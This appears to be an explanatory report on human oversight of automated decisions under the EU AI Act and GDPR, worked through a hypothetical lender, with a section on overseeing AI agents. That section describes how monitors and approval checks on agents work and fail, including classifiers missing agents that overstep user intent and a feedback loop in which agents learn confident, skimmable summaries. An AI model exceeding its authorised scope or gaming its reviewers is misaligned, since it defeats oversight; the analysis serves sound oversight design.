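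The lender could reduce these burdens by requiring the same short note whether an officer agrees or disagrees. The notes would also provide the evidence of review that Uber lacked.

### Reviewers in real casework

Some staff resist a system's advice. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one to ten beside each application, and the researchers randomly chose which of two equally accurate models supplied it. The models gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants. Showing the higher score did not meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely.

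These officers had essays, recommendation letters and other material that the models did not use, and the university did not use the scores to advance or reject anyone. The lender's officers receive a proposed decision, which is harder to treat as just one piece of evidence. The experiment also measured whether the score influenced officers, not whether their judgments were correct. People who ignore all advice will not be misled by a wrong score, but they will also not benefit from an accurate one.

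Lee and colleagues describe research in which child welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow a risk score when the system had displayed an incorrect one, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff judgement reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation from 20 per cent with the algorithm alone to 9 per cent.

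In other deployments, human review seems to have become nominal, but the evidence varies in strength. A court made the finding against Uber, though it concerned what the company could prove. The ICO, a regulator, gives no count of cases for its conclusion about recruiters, and the EDPS gives no approval rate for the Durham police.

Some claims have even weaker support. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a decision-support tool for welfare caseworkers. A public register stresses that the caseworker has the final say, but one participant in the research pointed out that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to explain to quality assurance staff why they departed from the tool's advice. These pressures could plausibly make review a formality, but the participant did not report that caseworkers had actually responded this way.

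Even a precise approval rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how many proposals were wrong. If officers confirmed 995 of 1,000 proposals and 300 of the 1,000 were wrong, they caught at most five errors, or less than 2 per cent. If only five were wrong, the same approval rate could mean that they caught every error.

### What experiments can show about trained staff

Experiments can show that wrong advice lowers accuracy or that a warning raises it, because researchers assign people to conditions at random and know which answers are wrong. Experiments are less useful for predicting how many errors a particular organisation's staff will catch. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

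The lender's officers might do much better than Beck and colleagues' participants on errors that require knowledge of the rules, because those participants were laypeople in an online experiment, with no training in the work and no applicant to answer to. The medical experts in the other studies knew their field and still followed wrong advice, which answers part of this objection. But those studies had between 27 and 72 participants, who worked on test images or written cases instead of treating patients. The JRC study had many more professionals, but they judged strangers from six characteristics instead of a full file.

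Experiments could also overstate how many errors reviewers catch. Participants may concentrate for an hour because they know someone is studying them, whereas an officer who has cleared 48 files a day for a year may not. Asking officers how well they catch errors would not settle the matter. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checking code written by AI agents were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects in some tasks than in others.

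### Why escalated cases may differ

The experiments described here do not compare escalated cases with ordinary ones, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to the lender's queue. In that queue, 300 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, the same 30 per cent error rate as in the 40 mammograms that followed the trust-building set. The officers should therefore be less prone to the inattention that comes with rare errors.

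They also get a warning that the radiologists did not, because an application reaches them only when the system's confidence is low. If their screen shows the low confidence and the reason for it, and not only "Proposed decision: refuse", they have something like the case-by-case rating that helped the 72 physicians.

However, escalated applications are harder than average. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is difficult to verify, and a model's assessment of an ambiguous loan application is difficult to verify almost by definition. If the file doesn't contain enough information to determine the right outcome, an officer who rereads it carefully will be no more able to determine it than the model was.

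Officers can still help by finding out something new. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added more to the AI's recommendations when they collected and used "soft" information about a borrower, which standard data fields don't capture. The loan evaluators Lu and Zhang studied also did best when they had plenty of information. An officer with 40 minutes can phone a freelancer about an irregular payment or request another bank statement, while one with two minutes has little beyond the facts that left the system unsure.

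## Whether people can oversee AI agents by approving their actions

A loan officer who reviews a proposed refusal has one decision to check. An AI agent is harder to review because it pursues a goal through many steps, using software tools such as databases and email. An agent preparing a loan application might open the applicant's documents, ask for a missing bank statement, compare the deposits with the payslip, update the file and draft a decision. An officer could review each action, the plan before the agent starts, or the whole task at the end.

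A reviewer who looks at actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up across them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and declines low-priority meetings. Each refusal may look sensible, but together they could cut a student off from supervision. Reviewing the pattern later would reveal the harm only after the student had lost the meetings. Checking every action would avoid some of these problems, but it would remove the reason for using an agent.

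### When an agent is a high-risk system

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that Article 14 applies to agents, as to other systems, only if they are high-risk. The lender's agent is high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness. A coding agent for the lender's programmers is normally not high-risk, because Annex III does not list software development.

Many agents have no single purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat such general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

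If a provider excludes credit scoring and the lender uses the agent for it anyway, the lender can become the provider and take on the design duties in Article 14. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) gives the example of an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, and concludes that someone must be the provider of a high-risk system in that case.

Most published data on approvals comes from coding agents. It shows how people respond to permission requests, but mostly in work that the high-risk rules do not cover.

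### How agents ask for permission

OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes two layers of control. A sandbox sets technical limits on the agent, such as which folders it can change and whether it can reach the internet. An approval policy determines when the agent must ask the user before acting.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a default mode in which Codex can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands within those limits. Codex must wait for the user to approve anything else, often a routine network request. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

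This is escalation triggered by a fixed rule. The user is asked to approve only the listed actions. Because the rule depends on the type of action and not on how likely the action is to be wrong, most requests concern harmless steps.

The lender could let its agent read documents freely but require approval before it emails an applicant, changes a recorded income or issues a decision. The scope of each approval would matter, because an officer who allowed all emails for the session after seeing a routine reminder would also have allowed a refusal letter sent an hour later.

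### What users do with the requests

Anthropic has published detailed figures on its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Behaviour of Claude Code users | Share | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests approved | 97% | August 2026 |
| Plans rejected | 39% | August 2026 |
| Interactive sessions started with permission checks off | 25% | August 2026 |
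| Sessions with full automatic approval, users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% | February 2026 |
| Sessions with full automatic approval, users with 750 sessions | Over 40% | February 2026 |
| Turns interrupted, users with around 10 sessions | 5% | February 2026 |
| Turns interrupted, more experienced users | About 9% | February 2026 |

A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

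Users approve 97 per cent of requests, but most requests are probably safe, so users' settings are better evidence of whether they are careless. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had similarly allowed every command beginning with "python".

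Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a sign that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

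Anthropic measured detection directly in a controlled test. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what was being measured. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

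The company's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People caught six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only slightly, to 943, or 89.6 per cent.

The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so developers might be more careful with a real project. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent can work longer without interruption. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to dismiss, and an officer who approves an agent's actions all day would face many more than 50 requests.

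### How many requests one person can examine

Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to read a request and decide. With no breaks or other work, the officer can review 120 requests an hour. An agent that acts every three seconds takes 1,200 actions an hour, so reviewing them all would take ten hours for every hour the agent worked.

A trigger reduces the officer's load. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues report that 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed the user's approval. At that rate, the lender's agent would make about 86 requests an hour, which the officer would need 43 minutes to read. The officer could keep up with one agent but not two. If each request took two minutes, perhaps because the officer had to compare an income with a bank statement, an hour's requests would take almost three hours.

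Unlike applications in the lender's queue, these requests stop the agent until someone answers. If each review took 30 seconds, an hour of the agent's work would take an hour and 43 minutes. Careful reading therefore delays the officer, who can remove the delay immediately by switching to automatic approval.

### The argument that approving makes people worse overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents wear down the abilities that oversight requires. Users want the task finished but must also look for reasons to stop it. To judge a request properly, they need to remember the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions, and anticipate what the next action might cause. But the agent produces material faster than they can read it. After many requests, users develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention.

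Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point about lost practice to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that beginners may never learn a task well enough to recognise a mistake. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

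They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, the agent may produce more such summaries, and users may then check its work even less carefully.

The support for these claims varies. Anthropic's test is good evidence that people catch fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulate. The claim about lost skill relies on research into other forms of automation and on early studies, including one of brain activity in people who used a language model to write essays. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

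One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a result to evaluate, whereas people overseeing an agent have to authorise its actions while following its plan as it unfolds. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which suggests some adaptation. But they also use automatic approval more, so the increase in interruptions doesn't show that they became better at judging individual requests.

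Mitchell and colleagues accept that clearer explanations and better logs, which others expect to solve the problem, do help. But they say a better interface won't make up for a session that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and keeping the overseer separate from anyone who benefits from the approval.

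Employers could also monitor whether reviewers spend less time on requests or disagree less often as a shift goes on. The paper warns that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to rate employees' performance.

### Irreversible actions, limits and plans

The lender could require approval only for actions that it can't undo or that involve a lot of money. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies use its models, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, the lender's agent would make about ten approval requests an hour. An officer who spent two minutes on each would need about 20 minutes of each hour.

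The share could be higher in lending, where an agent writes to applicants and issues decisions. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, and Anthropic used its own model to classify them. The lender would also have to decide what counts as irreversible. It can withdraw a mistaken refusal, but it probably won't if the applicant never complains, so refusals should be on the list.

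Limits on what an agent can do work even when nobody is paying attention. If an agent cannot transfer money, for example, no reviewer has to stop a bad transfer. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission, participants consider an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action might look acceptable on its own, but together they could send applicants' records outside the company and destroy the originals. Henri Sirkkavaara favours scoring every action and sending the riskiest to people, and presents an open-source tool for this purpose. Remy Wehrung answers that the organisation should first justify granting all three permissions together.

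For the lender, removing an unnecessary permission is the better first step because it requires no further attention from officers. But the lender can only set limits for dangers it anticipates. Baum and colleagues therefore propose giving the agent reasons, priorities and conditions for handing a case to a person, as well as fixed rules. The person responsible then inspects what the agent did and revises these instructions. For instance, the research leader could tell the agent to protect students' access to supervision, then check whether its refusals had done so.

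This proposal demands a lot of both the agent and the person. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation could produce the instructions and inspection records without really controlling anything. They also think current agents probably do not meet the proposal's technical requirements. Where effective oversight depends on those requirements, they would postpone high-risk uses until agents can meet them.

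Plan approval gives people fewer and more substantial decisions. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that Claude Code users engage with plans more than with single requests, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another method rather than because they spotted a danger. An agent can also carry out a sound plan badly. An officer who approves "verify the applicant's income" can't know that the agent will later misread the payslip.

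Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all its changes together. The lender could have an officer approve the plan and then review the whole file before any decision goes out. The officer would again review a loan application, with the agent's changes as part of the evidence.

### Automated review that escalates to people

Both companies now let software answer most permission requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in its project folder without further review. A classifier, a model that labels actions as allowed or blocked, checks most other actions, including commands and web requests. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The system escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

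Anthropic announced that this would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans.

OpenAI uses a separate agent as the reviewer. In its snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. The working agent found an alternative for four of the seven denied requests, and only three reached a person. At the same rate, an officer overseeing the lender's agent would get one request roughly every three hours.

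These reviewers still miss dangerous actions. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the cases it missed, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of artificial cases of overeager behaviour.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work.

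Neither company presents automated review as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The same advice applies to a lender whose agent makes decisions about people's loans.

### Whether automated review is oversight by natural persons

Article 14 requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Those who think automated review can meet this requirement note that the article does not require a person to perform every check. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, another discussion on the Commission's forum, Wehrung argues that software could do much of the monitoring as long as it keeps human oversight available and effective. Article 14(3) lets providers build oversight measures into a system, and an automated reviewer that blocks an action and alerts an officer could be one of them. Article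 14(4) covers the abilities to override and stop a system, which Baum and colleagues connect to automatic hand-offs to a person.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that sending every action to a person would satisfy the letter of Article 14 of the EU AI Act "while defeating its purpose". But it also describes a person approving or rejecting a proposed action, with a record of the decision, as the kind of oversight the Act envisages.

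The opposing answer is that software is not a natural person, and the actions it approves go ahead without a person's approval. In the forum discussion, Mototsugu Shiraki accepts that AI can verify that an oversight step took place, but argues that it cannot supply the human judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that Article 14(4) depends on people being able to follow a system's behaviour as it happens and to stop or reverse it, which is hard with agents. An automated reviewer may prevent harm without helping the officer understand what the agent is doing.

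Neither answer has official backing, since the forum posts are personal opinions and the Commission's classification guidelines do not settle the point. The more defensible reading is that software can do much of the checking but cannot be the overseer. On that reading, people must also oversee the automated reviewer, just as they must oversee the lender's confidence trigger.

In OpenAI's snapshot, a person who answered only the three escalated requests would learn nothing about the 713 that the reviewer approved. The lender would need someone with the authority to change the reviewer's rules or halt the agent, who would also read a sample of the approvals and watch for changes in what the reviewer blocks. At the lender's rate of about 86 requests an hour, reading one approval in ten for two minutes each would take about 17 minutes an hour. The draft standard's clause on when real-time intervention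 is infeasible may eventually clarify how much of this work a provider can replace with other controls.

The answer is clearer under the GDPR. If the agent refuses an applicant after an automated reviewer approves the action, the refusal is still a solely automated decision because no person has considered the application.

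## How to test whether an escalation arrangement is adequate

An auditor can confirm within an hour that the lender employs four officers, has an override button and follows a written procedure. Finding out whether those officers would stop a wrongful refusal takes much longer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods of compliance testing that range from checklists to empirical tests of effectiveness.

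### Checklists and empirical tests

A checklist turns the legal text into items that an auditor can tick. Langer and colleagues give examples that closely follow Article 14 of the AI Act: the overseer knows about automation bias, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has more detailed guiding questions on the abilities in Article 14(4). The questions on overriding, for example, cover how overseers learn that an output needs attention, whether they can correct outputs outside predefined exceptional cases, and how the system logs a reversal.

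A checklist takes little effort to apply, and one missing item can be enough to show that an arrangement is inadequate. If nobody at the lender can halt the system, for example, an auditor can find the fault without running an experiment. Passing every item is weaker evidence that the arrangement is adequate. The physicians in Pakistan would have passed an item on training, and they still followed wrong advice. Langer and colleagues add that no checklist can be complete, because an auditor could always add items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

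In an empirical test, staff oversee the system for a set time while researchers measure whether the staff detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance by showing some staff the score immediately and others only after they have recorded their own view. These tests give direct evidence of effectiveness, but they require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not apply in other settings.

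The lender has only four officers, so if they were split into two groups, the results would reflect differences between the officers more than differences between the screens. A crossover design would work better, because each officer uses both screens on different files. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a crossover study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

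It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat a test, for example after a model update or a change of staff, but one result is probably not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier behaviour. A test in the first few months would have measured behaviour that did not last.

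Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an empirical test wherever a checklist does not give a clear result. The lender should therefore test every item about what officers notice or understand, because a training certificate cannot prove either.

Some requirements are hard to test by any method. Fairness has several definitions that cannot all be met at once, so two testers may disagree about whether a decision was an error. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, especially if the organisation justifies it afterwards as the best available. The draft European standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, but its requirements are not final. Meanwhile, the lender can at least decide before a test which result would count as failure.

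### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, builds on its 2025 briefing. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves, and states that it is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool". A private lender's answers to the checklist would not prove either compliance or a breach.

Several of its measures apply directly to escalation.

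| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documented roles and escalation procedures | Officers know where to send a case they cannot settle | Whether they send it |
| A tie-breaker for disagreements | Someone has the job of deciding | Whether the decision is right |
| Authority to stop the whole system without reprisal | Staff can halt a faulty model | Whether they would notice the fault |
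| A maximum workload per shift | Officers have time for each file | Whether they use it |
| Average reaction time | The pace of work has changed | Whether accuracy has changed |
| A record of all overrides | Which proposals officers reject | Which wrong proposals they accept |
| Injected anomalies | The share of planted mistakes that officers catch | Mistakes of other kinds |
| A sample of decision logs | Errors that never reached an officer | Errors that the auditors miss too |

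When reviewers disagree, the tie-breaker matters more than it may seem. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS recommends independent review by more than one person. Suppose two officers separately read every escalated file, and their mistakes are independent. As in the earlier example, each corrects half of the 300 wrong proposals and wrongly overturns 4 per cent of the 700 correct ones.

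A single officer would have left 178 wrong decisions. With two officers, if one objection is enough to overturn a proposal, the pair corrects 225 errors and creates 55, so 130 wrong decisions remain. If both must object, the pair corrects only 75 and creates one, so 226 remain. Adding a second officer therefore results in more wrong decisions if the system's proposal stands whenever the officers disagree.

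The benefit would be smaller than these figures, because officers who trained together tend to miss the same things. The EDPS briefing distinguishes sequential review, where the second person checks the first's decision, from parallel review, where neither knows what the other decided. Parallel review protects independence better. The checklist also covers cases where a person disagrees with a high-confidence output, which the lender will face when it audits decisions outside the queue.

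The lender can test its authority to stop the system by rehearsing a shutdown. The system issues about 54 decisions per working hour without escalating them. If an officer who believes the model is faulty needs two hours to find a manager who can halt it, another 107 applicants will get its decisions in the meantime.

A limit of 12 files per officer per day would preserve the 40 minutes for each file, but it is easy to break. When one officer is ill, either 12 files wait or the other officers exceed the limit. Daily counts for each officer would show which happened. Average review times can mislead, since an average of 40 minutes could combine many two-minute approvals with a few very long reviews. Even the full distribution of times is only a warning sign, because Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy.

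The EDPS also says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, an organisation should deal with the risks before putting it into production. The EDPS gives no figure for "frequent". The lender's system is wrong in 5 per cent of all applications but in 30 per cent of those it escalates. The lender could argue that the second figure is high because the trigger picks out the applications the system is likely to get wrong. That argument would be more convincing if the system escalated those applications without proposing a decision, since it evidently has little basis for one.

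### Override rates and seeded errors

An override rate is the share of the system's proposals that reviewers change. The law firm DLA Piper observes in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, its July 2026 commentary on the checklist, that a rate near zero may mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers rely on it too much. The EDPS briefing gives an example of this ambiguity. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95 per cent of the time.

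According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO already wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. If both were true of a reviewer, their decisions might count as solely automated.

A low override rate can mean that the system makes few mistakes or that reviewers miss most of them. Testers can tell which by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. Suppose two lenders each have an override rate of 2 per cent on 1,000 escalated proposals. The first lender's system made 20 mistakes and officers corrected them all, while the second's made 300 and officers corrected 20. If each lender adds 50 seeded errors and officers treat them like real ones, the first team should catch nearly all of them and the second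 about three.

The result of a seeded test is an estimate. If the lender's officers catch 40 of 50, their measured detection rate is 80 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is 0.8, *n* is 50, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, which runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. In a month with 300 wrong proposals, officers might therefore miss between about 33 and 100. If officers caught 160 of 200 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to between 74 and 85 per cent.

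A test that contains only errors would reward an officer who rejects everything, so it also needs files on which the system was right. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling real warning signs from harmless ones. A common measure of this ability is:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false overturn rate)

In this formula, *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A team that catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 4 per cent of correct proposals scores 2.59. A second team that catches 90 per cent of errors but wrongly overturns 20 per cent of correct proposals scores 2.12. The second team would leave 170 wrong decisions in the queue, compared with 88 for the first, even though it looks better if the lender counts only the errors caught.

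The kinds of errors seeded in the test matter as much as their number. The lender's officers would look much better on a test made up of garbled figures, which Beck and colleagues' participants caught most often, than on one made up of misclassified income. The lender should model the seeded errors on those found through complaints, appeals and audits, and report the detection rate for each kind.

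Planted mistakes must not reach real applicants. AESIA confines its forced-error mode to test environments, while the EDPS recommends regularly injecting errors whenever this would not harm individuals or impair operators' performance. The EDPS cites Threat Image Projection, airport security software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. The lender could do something similar with fictional applicants whose files cannot trigger a payment or a letter.

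Officers should know that the lender plants errors, but not where. The results are far too imprecise to rate individual officers. If an officer catches 10 of 12 planted errors, the 95 per cent interval for that officer's detection rate is about 55 to 95 per cent. Rating officers on these scores could also encourage them to reject sound proposals just to be safe.

### Sampling the decisions that nobody escalated

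Someone has to examine decisions that were issued without review to find the cases the trigger missed. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10 per cent of logs, and recommends including different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals.

A random sample of 900 of the lender's 9,000 unescalated decisions should contain about 20 of the 200 hidden errors. The number would usually vary by chance between 12 and 28 from month to month, so the lender would estimate between 120 and 280 hidden errors. With 300 errors in the queue, its estimate of trigger recall would be between 52 and 71 per cent. This assumes the lender knows the queue contains 300 errors, which would require a careful second reading of some escalated files.

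These figures assume that auditors catch every error in the sample. If seeded errors show that they catch only half, the lender can correct for it:

estimated errors in the sample = errors found ÷ auditors' detection rate

Ten errors found at a 50 per cent detection rate suggest 20 in the sample and 200 among all 9,000.

Finding no errors does not mean that there are none. If 300 randomly chosen decisions contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

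(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

For the lender, that would be up to 90 wrong decisions a month. Dividing three by the sample size is a shortcut that gives almost the same answer.

The problem is worse for small groups. If 450 of the 9,000 decisions concern recent immigrants, the 10 per cent sample contains about 45 of those decisions, and finding no errors among them would still be compatible with an error rate of over 6 per cent. The lender would need to sample more heavily from that group and then weight the results so that the oversampling does not distort the overall estimate.

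Checking for bias may also require sensitive data that the lender does not hold. A new Article 4a of the AI Act, in the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, where other data would not suffice, and with strict safeguards. The article does not require anyone to carry out these checks.

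Auditors also need a way to decide what counts as an error. Repayments eventually provide some evidence about approvals, but not about refusals. The best available check is for an experienced officer to decide the application again from the original documents, without seeing the system's answer. Two officers could do this for some files, and the lender should count their disagreements as disputed judgements, separate from clear errors such as the misread payslip.

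### What the logs must contain

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor the system.

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must identify the people who verified each match. It therefore does not expressly require a credit-scoring log to show who reviewed an application, what they saw or why they agreed.

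*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, as published by the Future of Life Institute, sets the same minimum for providers. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their other regulatory documentation.

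Keeping records for six months may not be long enough for a lender, since a borrower who should not have got a loan might not default until the second year. Keeping them longer has to be compatible with data protection law, but the lender could delete data it no longer needs and keep a smaller record of the decision and its reasons.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, provides some of the missing detail on what to record. It recommends logging reviewers' decisions, any action they took to challenge or override the system, and the considerations behind their final decision. It also suggests testing the review process on a sample of decisions. The lender's record should cover cases where reviewers agreed with the system as well as those where they overrode it.

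A company can have a retention policy without having the logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often cannot show that their policy covers the system in question or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs. It adds that organisational charts do not show who may intervene, what prompts them to do so, or what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An auditor could test both the logs and the intervention procedures at the lender by picking ten decisions from five months ago and asking staff to reconstruct them.

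### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems in finance and insurance, including credit scoring. The lender therefore has to do this assessment, but a private company that uses AI only to recruit staff normally does not.

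The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often the deployer will use it;
- the people and groups it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how the deployer will implement human oversight under the instructions for use;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints.

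An honest description of the lender's oversight would state that officers review 1,000 applications a month and the system decides the other 9,000 alone. The lender would struggle to describe the risks to applicants properly without considering errors in those 9,000. But Article 27 requires a description of the oversight measures, not test results showing that they work, so a lender could complete the assessment without planting an error or reading a sample.

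The assessment still gives a supervisor something to check. The lender must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the information when it considers that something has changed. If the lender later halved its team of officers, the description it gave the authority would no longer be accurate.

The 2026 amendments let a deployer refer to or reuse the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, a similar exercise under the GDPR. The EU's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire template. A Commission list on IPEX, a website where parliaments in the EU exchange information, includes guidelines with that template among those being prepared. In the meantime, *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers a five-phase method and its own questionnaire. It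 is mainly for public authorities, but other deployers can use it.

### Eight criteria applied to the lender

The legal texts and guidance yield eight criteria for judging an escalation arrangement. In the table, "legal duty" means a requirement in legislation, "guidance" means advice from a regulator or supervisor that does not bind the lender, and "inference" means a step that the evidence supports but no official text prescribes. The AI Act duties in the table start on 2 December 2027.

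| Criterion | Legal duty | Guidance or inference | The lender's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Follow the provider's instructions, including any on which cases need review (AI Act, Article 26) | Inference: measure trigger recall | Doubtful. A fixed quota may conflict with the instructions, and recall is only 60 per cent |
| Competence | Assign oversight to competent, trained people (Article 26) | Guidance: train staff on known failures. Inference: test them with seeded errors | Unproven. Officers miss half of the errors they see |
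| Information | Enable overseers to interpret outputs correctly (Article 14) | Guidance: reviewers consider all relevant data | Inadequate if the payslip is not readily available beside the extracted income |
| Time | Give overseers the necessary support (Article 26), with no set minimum per case | Guidance: limit the workload per shift | Good on paper, at 40 minutes per file |
| Authority | Enable overseers to override outputs and stop the system (Article 14), and give them authority (Article 26) | Guidance: protect staff who stop it from reprisal | Adequate for single files. Someone must also be able to halt the system |
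| Timing | A person must take part before the decision for it not to be solely automated (GDPR and UK GDPR) | Guidance: review while the outcome can still change | Met for 1,000 applications and not for 9,000 |
| Coverage of unescalated cases | Monitor the system's operation (Article 26). Solely automated decisions also need safeguards, and under the GDPR an exception | Guidance: sample the logs. Inference: choose cases at random and correct for errors that auditors miss | Not met by the queue |
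| Records | Keep system logs for at least six months (Article 26) | Guidance: record reviewers' reasons. Inference: record agreements too | Inadequate if the log shows only a name and a click |

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent. The amended Article 4 does not lower that standard for the lender. It sets a general duty for all AI systems, which requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

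Under the other provision, in Article 26, financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. If the lender is a bank, its financial supervisor's requirements may therefore determine how it monitors the 9,000 decisions. The exception covers only monitoring, so the lender must still assign competent overseers and comply with the GDPR.

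The lender does best on time, which is also the easiest criterion to document, and worst on coverage, but one additional officer could do the missing tests. Reading 200 random unescalated decisions a month at 40 minutes each takes about 133 hours, and 50 seeded files take another 33. Over a year, the lender would examine 2,400 unescalated decisions and should find about 53 errors if its auditors missed none. It would be slow to detect a faulty update from a sample this small, so it would also need to compare refusal rates between groups every week.

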